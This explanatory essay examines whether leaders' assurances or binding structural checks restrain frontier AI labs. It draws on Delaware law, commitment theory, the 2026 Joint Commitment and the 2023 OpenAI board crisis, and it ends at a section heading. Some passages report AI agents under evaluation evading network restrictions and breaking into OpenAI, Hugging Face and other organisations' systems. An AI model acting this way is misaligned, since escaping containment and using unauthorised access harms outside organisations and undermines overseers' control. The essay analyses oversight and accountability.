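# Trusting well-intentioned leaders versus binding structural checks at AI labs

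## How frontier AI companies are controlled, and what the dispute is about

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. At each lab, a small group of executives decides how quickly to build stronger models, how much to test them and when to release them. Those decisions affect many people who own no shares in the company, had no part in choosing its leaders and may never use its products. The companies themselves say the harm could be severe. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that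 Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

When asked what restrains them, leaders of AI companies have often offered assurances, meaning public statements that nobody else can enforce about how they will act or what holds them back. In a well-known example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the board can fire him. Critics instead want structural checks, which give someone other than the leader the power to stop, reverse or punish a decision. Understanding the dispute requires a little company law, mostly from Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated.

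### Boards, votes and duties

A company's board of directors has final authority over how the company runs. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives among the board's tasks. The chief executive runs the business from day to day and answers to the board, but is often also a member of it. At Anthropic, for example, chief executive Dario Amodei is a director, and president Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

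In most startups, investors also sit on the board. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually receive shares with special privileges in return for their money and insist on board seats, from which they can replace the management, approve budgets or push for a sale. These investors can therefore dismiss a founder, but they want a return on their money, so a founder who held back a profitable product for safety reasons could expect little help from them.

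A share normally carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote on matters such as electing directors, but companies can separate the two. Class A shares, the only Anthropic shares the public can buy, carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder decisions. A large exception is the election of directors, most of whom are chosen by a separate trust. Class A holders divide the other 49.9% of the vote, however many Class A shares exist. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A holders. The Class F share lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founder control of this general kind has become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing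 that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. Under Delaware law, a director breaches the duty of loyalty by steering the company into an unfair deal with a business that the director owns, and may breach the duty of care by approving a merger without reading the material facts. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, they will not second-guess a decision that a board made carefully and in good faith, with most directors free of conflicts, even if it turns out to be unwise.

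Directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the public. The duties don't cover stockholders' interests outside the company either. In a suit against Meta's leaders on behalf of investors who hold shares across the whole market, the defendants acknowledged that they ran Meta only for Meta's benefit, and Delaware courts dismissed the claim because directors' duties are specific to their own firm. The duty of loyalty does forbid directors to break the law for profit, so an AI safety statute would bind a board in a way that a general concern for humanity does not.

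### Structures meant to protect a mission

Several frontier labs found the ordinary company unsuitable for a technology they thought dangerous, and borrowed other legal forms.

One form of control is the nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that owns or controls a business. The standard example is OpenAI in 2023, when a nonprofit's board controlled a subsidiary that could pay investors only a limited profit. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on that board. Investors could not vote the directors out, but Microsoft had other leverage because it supplied the computing that OpenAI's models ran on and could have withheld it. The board dismissed Altman that November, but he was back within days. OpenAI has since reorganised its business as a public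 benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and that purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

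The duty to balance is limited. The public purpose gives directors no duty to any particular person, and the law treats their duty to balance as met if their decision was informed, free of conflicts and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Someone harmed by a model who owned no stock could not bring this claim.

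Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) summarise the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private company short of capital had agreed to a financing that would raise two investors' share of its stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors who negotiated it. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek only the best price for stockholders, as they would in an ordinary sale of control. It dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not shown that the committee was uninformed or conflicted. By the same reasoning, a board would be fairly safe in court whether it gave up revenue to delay a risky model or released the model after weighing the danger.

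A purpose trust holds property to serve an aim, whereas an ordinary trust holds it for the benefit of particular people. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes a purpose trust valid even though it has no identifiable beneficiary. Without a beneficiary, nobody has an obvious reason to complain if the trustees neglect the aim, so the statute allows the trust's terms to name a person who may enforce the trust.

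The outdoor clothing company Patagonia shows how a business can use a mission trust. In 2022 its founding family moved all the voting stock, about 2% of the shares, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which approves board appointments and changes to the company's charter. The other 98%, worth around $3 billion, went to an environmental nonprofit. Family members and their closest advisers were to oversee the trust, according to Fortune (2022). A commentary in Fortune (2022) the following week objected that the family had kept control while giving away the profits. Critics could make the same objection to any mission trust whose overseers come from the founders' circle.

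### How much money is now involved

OpenAI began in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Its founders presented not needing to make money as an advantage of being a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the research would need far more money, and they created the for-profit subsidiary to raise it.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported a $122 billion funding round that valued it at about $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By early November its valuation had reportedly reached $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic went public two weeks later in an $81 billion offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026). Existing holders sold a small part of that stock, so Anthropic's own proceeds were about $79 billion before fees, based on its published share counts (Anthropic, 2026). This was nearly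 eighty times the total OpenAI's backers had pledged eleven years earlier.

Sales have also grown but do not yet cover costs. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to company filings cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). A company losing money has to keep its investors willing to fund it. The leaders' own fortunes are also at stake. Each Anthropic co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the listing price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

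### The positions

Some hold that the best safeguard available is to put capable leaders of good character, who understand the danger, in charge and let a well-informed board remove them if they go wrong. They argue that the decisions are technical and come quickly, and that nobody can write rules in advance for systems that do not yet exist. OpenAI's founders reasoned partly in this way when they wrote that the world would need a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. Delaware law is lenient towards directors for a related reason, which is that fear of being judged in hindsight would make boards too timid. But that leniency exists for the sake of stockholders, who chose to take the risk, while people outside the company did not.

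Supporters of founder control can also point to stock returns. In Ritter's data, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This is weak evidence for trusting the leaders of AI labs, because it measures shareholder returns rather than safety, and because founders of unusually promising companies may be the ones who can demand extra votes.

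The opposing view is that only constraints someone else can enforce are reliable. Outsiders cannot inspect a leader's character, and leaders change their minds, come under pressure or hand over to successors. A restraint that the leader can drop at will gives no protection when it is needed. Supporters of this view disagree about where the constraint should come from. Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Lévesque compared Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. If that is right, redesigning the board will not be enough and the pressure has to come from outside the company.

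Structural checks still require trust, because people have to enforce them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A check still adds protection if its enforcers are really independent of the people they check, because both then have to fail before harm results.

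An intermediate group trusts the present leaders but still wants binding checks on them. A leader who fully intends to keep a promise loses little by making it enforceable, and gains protection against investors who want it broken and some control over successors. The drawback is that if the promise turns out to be a mistake, the leader can no longer correct it. This group and those who would leave leaders free probably disagree mainly about how much weight to give that risk.

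### Honesty, constancy and the power to stop

Arguments about particular leaders tend to mix questions that need separate answers. One is whether the leader is honest, that is, whether they mean what they say and tell their own board the truth. OpenAI's directors gave this as their reason for removing Sam Altman in 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

A leader who makes a commitment honestly may still abandon it later. OpenAI's founders may have been sincere in 2015 when they said the organisation would do without financial returns. Four years later it was seeking investors, because the work cost more than they had foreseen. People can disagree about whether that decision was right without accusing anyone of lying.

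Whether anyone could stop a leader who changed course depends on charters, contracts and statutes, and on what happens when someone tries to use them, rather than on the leader's character. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a safety committee of the nonprofit has the authority to halt the release. Frazier could find no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that such a decision must go to the board.

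A recent pledge shows how easily good intentions can be confused with binding checks. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in a commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, and the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* uses both terms together. Signing may be some evidence that the leaders are sincere, and breaking a public promise would embarrass them, but the commitment gives nobody the power to stop a company that later abandons it.

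## What makes a check binding

President Trump called the September pledge "morally binding". Understanding what that could mean requires separating four things that people often conflate when they discuss what restrains an AI company.

A chief executive may sincerely intend to delay a dangerous model rather than profit from it, but nobody else can observe that intention directly. If the chief executive describes it to an interviewer, the statement is an assurance. A voluntary commitment is a promise that the company publishes, usually in more exact terms. It can outlast the chief executive who made it, but the company can rewrite or withdraw it. A board committee that had to approve every release would be a structural check, as would a regulator who could fine the company.

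Assurances are easy to mistake for structural checks because they are often about such checks. Altman's statement that the board could fire him, for example, did not change the board's power. Anyone who wants to know how effective that check is has to examine the board.

A check is binding when the person it restrains cannot waive or amend it alone, and when someone else can impose a consequence for a breach. Not all structural checks meet this standard. If a chief executive creates a safety committee with a veto over releases but can dissolve the committee alone, the veto lasts only as long as the chief executive wants it to.

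### Credible commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but even a sincere promise doesn't help, because both men know that he will have every reason to talk once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to reveal or commit some disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that going to the police would ruin the victim too.

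Schelling made the same point about company law. Textbooks list the ability to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could take to court would struggle to borrow money.

A commitment is credible, in this sense, when the person who made it cannot break it or would lose more than they gained by doing so. Patagonia's founding family gave up the option of selling control when it moved its voting stock into a trust. Where the option remains, a rough inequality describes the choice. Someone who cares only about the payoff will keep a promise if

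p × L > G

where G is the gain from breaking it, L is the loss that other people would impose, and p is the chance that they would notice the breach and impose that loss. Leaders care about other things too, but the inequality shows why growing commercial stakes matter: G grows with the business, while a fixed penalty does not. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $122 million a day, so a hypothetical fine of $10 million would equal roughly two hours of sales.

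Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) considers firms that depend on each other and can exploit each other once they have invested. A firm can reassure its partner by giving it a "hostage", such as a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Williamson saw that the holder may be tempted to keep the hostage without cause, so the best hostage is something the giver values but the holder has little use for. An AI lab could apply this by depositing money with an outsider who must give it to charity if the lab breaks a stated safety rule. If the outsider could keep the money, they would have a reason to report breaches that had not happened.

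The standard historical example is the English crown. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Stuart kings struggled to borrow because nothing could force them to repay. They forced subjects to lend, paid late and dismissed judges who displeased them. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, judges were harder to dismiss, and it was clear that a king who overreached could lose the throne. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast took as a sign that lenders now trusted the state. But England was at war for most of those years, and Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates on the debt stayed high for decades after the revolution.

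In the English case, the crown's wealthy lenders had a voice in Parliament, so the people with the most to lose from a broken promise could help enforce it. But most people whom an unsafe model might harm have no comparable voice in an AI company.

### Formal and effective power

Someone may have the right to stop a decision but be unable to use that right. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. In its model, the difference comes from information.

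Suppose a board can overrule its chief executive, and both investigate the options. The board finds the best one with probability E, and the chief executive finds it with probability e. If the board knows which option is best, it decides. If only the chief executive knows, the board accepts the chief executive's proposal, because some options are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If neither knows, they do nothing. The chief executive therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − E) × e.

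Suppose that a part-time board understands one question in ten, while the chief executive understands nine in ten. The board has final authority over every decision, yet the chief executive settles 81% of questions and the board settles 10%. This does little harm if they want the same things, but if they disagree about how much risk to take, the board's formal power protects the public only on the few questions it understands. In the model, closer supervision also gives the chief executive less reason to investigate carefully, because they expect the board to overrule them.

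Effective power also depends on money, staff and public pressure, as Microsoft's position at OpenAI in 2023 illustrated. It also depends on being able to act in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while they can still change the outcome. Its main example is an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, even someone with full authority to shut the agents down might have seen no reason to do so.

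### Six questions

These ideas suggest six questions to ask about any supposed restraint on an AI company:

1. What exactly does it require?
2. Who, other than the person it restrains, can enforce it?
3. Who can amend or waive it, and at what cost?
4. Can the enforcer see a breach?
5. What follows a breach?
6. Has anyone ever used or tested the power?

The answers to the questions about enforcement, amendment and consequences determine whether a check is binding on paper. The other answers help to show whether it would work. An enforcer can do little with a vague requirement, and one who cannot see a breach is in the same position as the ill-informed board. Past use matters because people may hesitate to use a power they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns about the bank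 for years. FINMA used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can cancel several good ones. For example, a precise and well-tested veto gives little protection if the chief executive can abolish it when it is needed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a shorter standard for judging a lab's account of who can stop a dangerous system. They ask for a named person who owns the decision, a date when the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has never used or tested its stop can meet the last requirement by admitting it. The number might be a count of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this count more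 informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops may mean either vigilant supervision or careless earlier work.

Their standard improves on the six questions by requiring the lab to name who is responsible. Committees can spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to explain why a model was released. But a lab could meet all four requirements with a stop that its chief executive controls and can abolish next month, because the standard does not cover amendments or the consequences of a breach. Rosenbacke and colleagues address that problem separately, treating publication as a first step that a lab can take alone, followed by a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop it, and then by law.

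The table below applies the six questions to four typical restraints. The interview remark is a chief executive's statement that the company would hold back a dangerous model. The safety policy, such as Anthropic's, sets out how a company will test and safeguard its models. The charter clause states the public purpose of a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the statute requires labs to report serious incidents to a state official.

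| Question | Interview remark | Published safety policy | Charter clause | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it require? | Little, unless the speaker defines "dangerous" | Potentially precise tests and safeguards | Balancing profit, affected people and a broad purpose | A report on defined events by a deadline |
| Who else can enforce it? | Nobody | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Only stockholders with a large enough stake | A public official |
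| Who can amend or waive it? | The speaker, at the price of embarrassment | The company, at the price of criticism | The board and stockholders together, which is easy if the leaders control both | The legislature, which companies can lobby |
| Can the enforcer see a breach? | There is no enforcer | Outsiders depend largely on what the company discloses | Partly, since stockholders can demand some records | Only if the company, its staff or an inspector reveals it |
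| What follows a breach? | Lost trust | Lost trust and perhaps resignations | A lawsuit, which informed and unconflicted directors should win | A fine or court order, if the law provides for one |
| Has anyone used or tested it? | There is no power to test | There is no outside power to test | Yes: a Delaware court dismissed the first such claims in July 2026 | It depends on the law, and a new one has no record |

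The charter clause is binding but requires little of a careful board. A safety policy can require much more, but no outsider can enforce it. A legislature could require each lab to follow its own published policy. The government could then enforce the policy, but labs would have a reason to publish weaker ones.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The pledge of 29 September 2026, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is a harder case because the companies promise to create structural checks but give nobody the power to make them do so. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of Altman. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign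 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump published it on his platform, Truth Social.

The signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to establish:

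- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team with the power to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
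- An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies are committed to them either way.

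The Joint Commitment had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

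Some of these requirements are definite, such as having an outside auditor. But the text does not define "robust" controls or set a level of danger at which a company must delay a model. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Unless the new standards change this, the company decides what is intended, so a lab with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

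Duball noted that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Faisal found no penalty for missing the December deadline. The reported terms don't prevent a company from leaving or require it to publish its auditor's findings. The reports go to the board committee, so the public might never learn that an auditor had found a serious fault. The arrangement's first real test is the deadline on 31 December.

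The Joint Commitment also falls short of the *Who Can Say No?* standard. It now has dates, but it assigns responsibility to teams and committees instead of named people, sets no number to measure, and does not expressly give anyone the power to halt a model.

Trump told reporters that the Joint Commitment he signed with AI CEOs was "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But it gives the White House no power equivalent to those Parliament and the courts held under the English settlement after 1688. Parliament could refuse the king money, and judges could rule against him without losing their posts. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the agreement a "nonbinding accord".

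AI companies' promises could lead to binding internal checks, depending on the details. A board committee would be a serious restraint if its written terms let it halt a release and the chief executive could not remove its members. But a founder who controls the election of directors could replace an inconvenient committee.

Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and pointed to bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcomed the access but argued that the plan left out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An auditor whom the company hires, pays and can replace has much less leverage. Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no lab that had said who outside the company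 could stop anything.

### What force a moral obligation has

A promise gives a leader a moral reason to keep it, and gives the people who relied on it a fair complaint if the leader breaks it. That can affect a leader with a conscience, but it matters to a leader who has changed their mind only if other people react in a way the leader cares about.

A company that breaks its commitment could damage its reputation. The Straits Times cited a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so the companies have trust to regain. Because the six signatories share a deadline, a company that hired no auditor would also compare badly with those that had. But a breach hurts a company's reputation only if people can see it. A company that hired an undemanding auditor, or ignored a good one in private, would probably suffer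 little damage.

Employees can see what happens inside a lab, and labs need them. A written pledge gives staff something to cite when they object, and they can resign or speak publicly if their managers ignore it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei called for a slower pace, though the timing does not show that the resignation caused this. Staff warnings often fail. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounted a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

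The pledge could also have some force if companies kept it to avoid stricter laws, but only if they believe such laws might follow. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, and Duball reported that he continued to oppose federal legislation, though Trump did say he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The signatories also have some influence over the president who would have to press them. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that money affected the pledge's terms, but it is a reason not to treat the White House as an independent enforcer.

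People close to the agreement disagreed about what should follow it. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu read as a declaration that the job was done. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework a largely positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

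Rosenbacke and colleagues use a historical precedent to show that supervision can begin as an agreement among the supervised and become law later. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks settled payments with one another through the New York clearing house, which examined its members when rumours spread and published what it found. The clearing house could suspend or expel a bank that failed its examination, but the signatories of the Joint Commitment have no comparable penalty for one another. Like the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the Joint Commitment leaves each company to carry out its own promises.

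### When a binding check is a bad one

If the six companies gave their committees and auditors enforceable powers, the checks would be binding but could still be harmful. Venture investors' power to dismiss a founder, for example, is binding and can work against safety. An official who can block a release could do so to favour a competitor, which is the danger Williamson saw in giving someone a valuable hostage.

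A badly designed penalty can also discourage the behaviour it is meant to encourage. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A law that fined labs for every incident they disclosed would be fully binding, but it would discourage labs from making such searches.

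## Does the power to fire the chief executive work as a check?

The journalist Emily Chang interviewed Sam Altman at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on the Future of AI*, 2023). She told him that he had an incredible amount of power and asked, "Why should we trust you?", according to Analytics India Magazine. "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here," he replied, as quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He added that he had no shares with extra votes and that OpenAI's board could fire him, which he thought was important.

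Altman did not claim that this was enough. He said that nobody should trust a single company, and that the board should eventually include all of humanity. At the same event he called for external audits and a certification process for models far larger than those of the day. He also stressed that he already had "enough money" and owned no equity in OpenAI, then worth $27 billion according to Robison (2023). But of the outside restraints he mentioned, only the board's power to fire him already existed. According to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, a WIRED article from November 2023, he spent that year presenting OpenAI's nonprofit structure as a barrier against irresponsible development.

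For the board's power to be a reason to worry less about Altman's character, four premises have to be true:

1. The board has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive.
2. The board learns what it needs to know about the chief executive's conduct.
3. Enough directors are willing to act on what they learn.
4. The dismissal holds.

A chief executive who works against the company's mission will lose the job if and only if all of these conditions are true. In that case, the public does not have to rely on the chief executive's good intentions.

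Even a board with undisputed legal power to fire the chief executive may be unlikely to do so successfully. Suppose a hypothetical board has a 70% chance of finding out about serious misconduct, a 60% chance of acting once it knows, and a 50% chance of making the dismissal last. The chance that it removes the chief executive for good is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or about one in five. Even if every dismissal were certain to last, the chance would rise only to 0.42. In practice, the steps also affect each other, since directors who doubt that a dismissal would last have less reason to attempt one.

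### The votes

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that they had lost confidence in him (Fortune, 2023). Two months later, Altman said of the dismissal that "the board did have all of the power there" (Pringle, 2024), so the first premise was true.

However, firing the chief executive took a majority of the six-member board, and a majority was hard to assemble. Three directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside. Even if the outside directors all agreed, they needed a fourth vote from an executive, and Sutskever provided it.

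In an October 2025 deposition, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left for other reasons. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Altman had meanwhile been trying to change the board's membership. He later told Bloomberg that he had objected to what he saw as directors' conflicts of interest and other problematic behaviour. In remarks quoted by Futurism, he said those directors disliked how he had tried to remove them. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. A chief executive may have good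 reasons to object to a director, but replacing Toner with someone friendlier to Altman would have left only three of six votes to dismiss him, even though the board's legal powers would have stayed the same.

The third premise was barely true in November 2023. It depended on a series of departures and on one executive's willingness to vote against his chief executive.

### What the directors knew

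Most of the public evidence about what the board knew comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company, sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Toner testified that the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said she was used to the board not being informed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that no one had communicated with it before the release. The directors therefore could not use their authority to question the launch beforehand.

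McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Before the trial, Toner had said that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had several times given it false information about the company's formal safety processes. The blog post *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* summarises her accusations.

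The board did eventually get information from Altman's colleagues. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions about removing him "disappear".

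This secrecy made the evidence hard to check. For example, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had relied on Murati's account and had not spoken to the colleague whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

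Some of the witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, and Murati now runs a competing AI startup. Sutskever has also founded a competitor, but when he gave his deposition he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. Murati's account is more persuasive because she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, yet said he was sometimes deceptive with her and others.

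The trial did not settle who was right about Altman's honesty, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's mission and its turn towards profit. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed those claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Altman testified that he believed he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

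The evidence suggests that OpenAI's board learned enough to lose trust in Altman but not enough to prove its case to anyone else, which became a problem as soon as it dismissed him.

### Why the dismissal did not last

The board appointed Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, demanded changes to OpenAI's governance, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Microsoft also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employees who followed them.

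More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman and Brockman returned. Altman later said that 97% or 98% of the company had signed. Murati's name came first on the letter, although she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

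Pringle quoted Altman's view that the letter showed commitment to OpenAI's mission, since a mass resignation would have "torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth. But the employees were threatening to resign to bring Altman back, and if the threat worked they would keep their equity. An employee who expected the company to collapse without him could have signed purely to protect that equity. We therefore cannot tell from the letter how much of the pressure came from loyalty and how much from the financial interests of "superstakeholders", parties with a large stake in a company's future profits but no formal control over it.

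The directors briefly looked for another way to run the company. Sutskever recalled a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, but the other directors were more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She could have been right in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might do so by closing a dangerous laboratory. But Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole staff. If they had accepted, much of the same work could have continued at Microsoft, beyond the nonprofit's control, so even a board willing to lose the company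 might have achieved little by refusing to bring Altman back.

On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to Altman's return. The fourth premise had failed within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### The outside review

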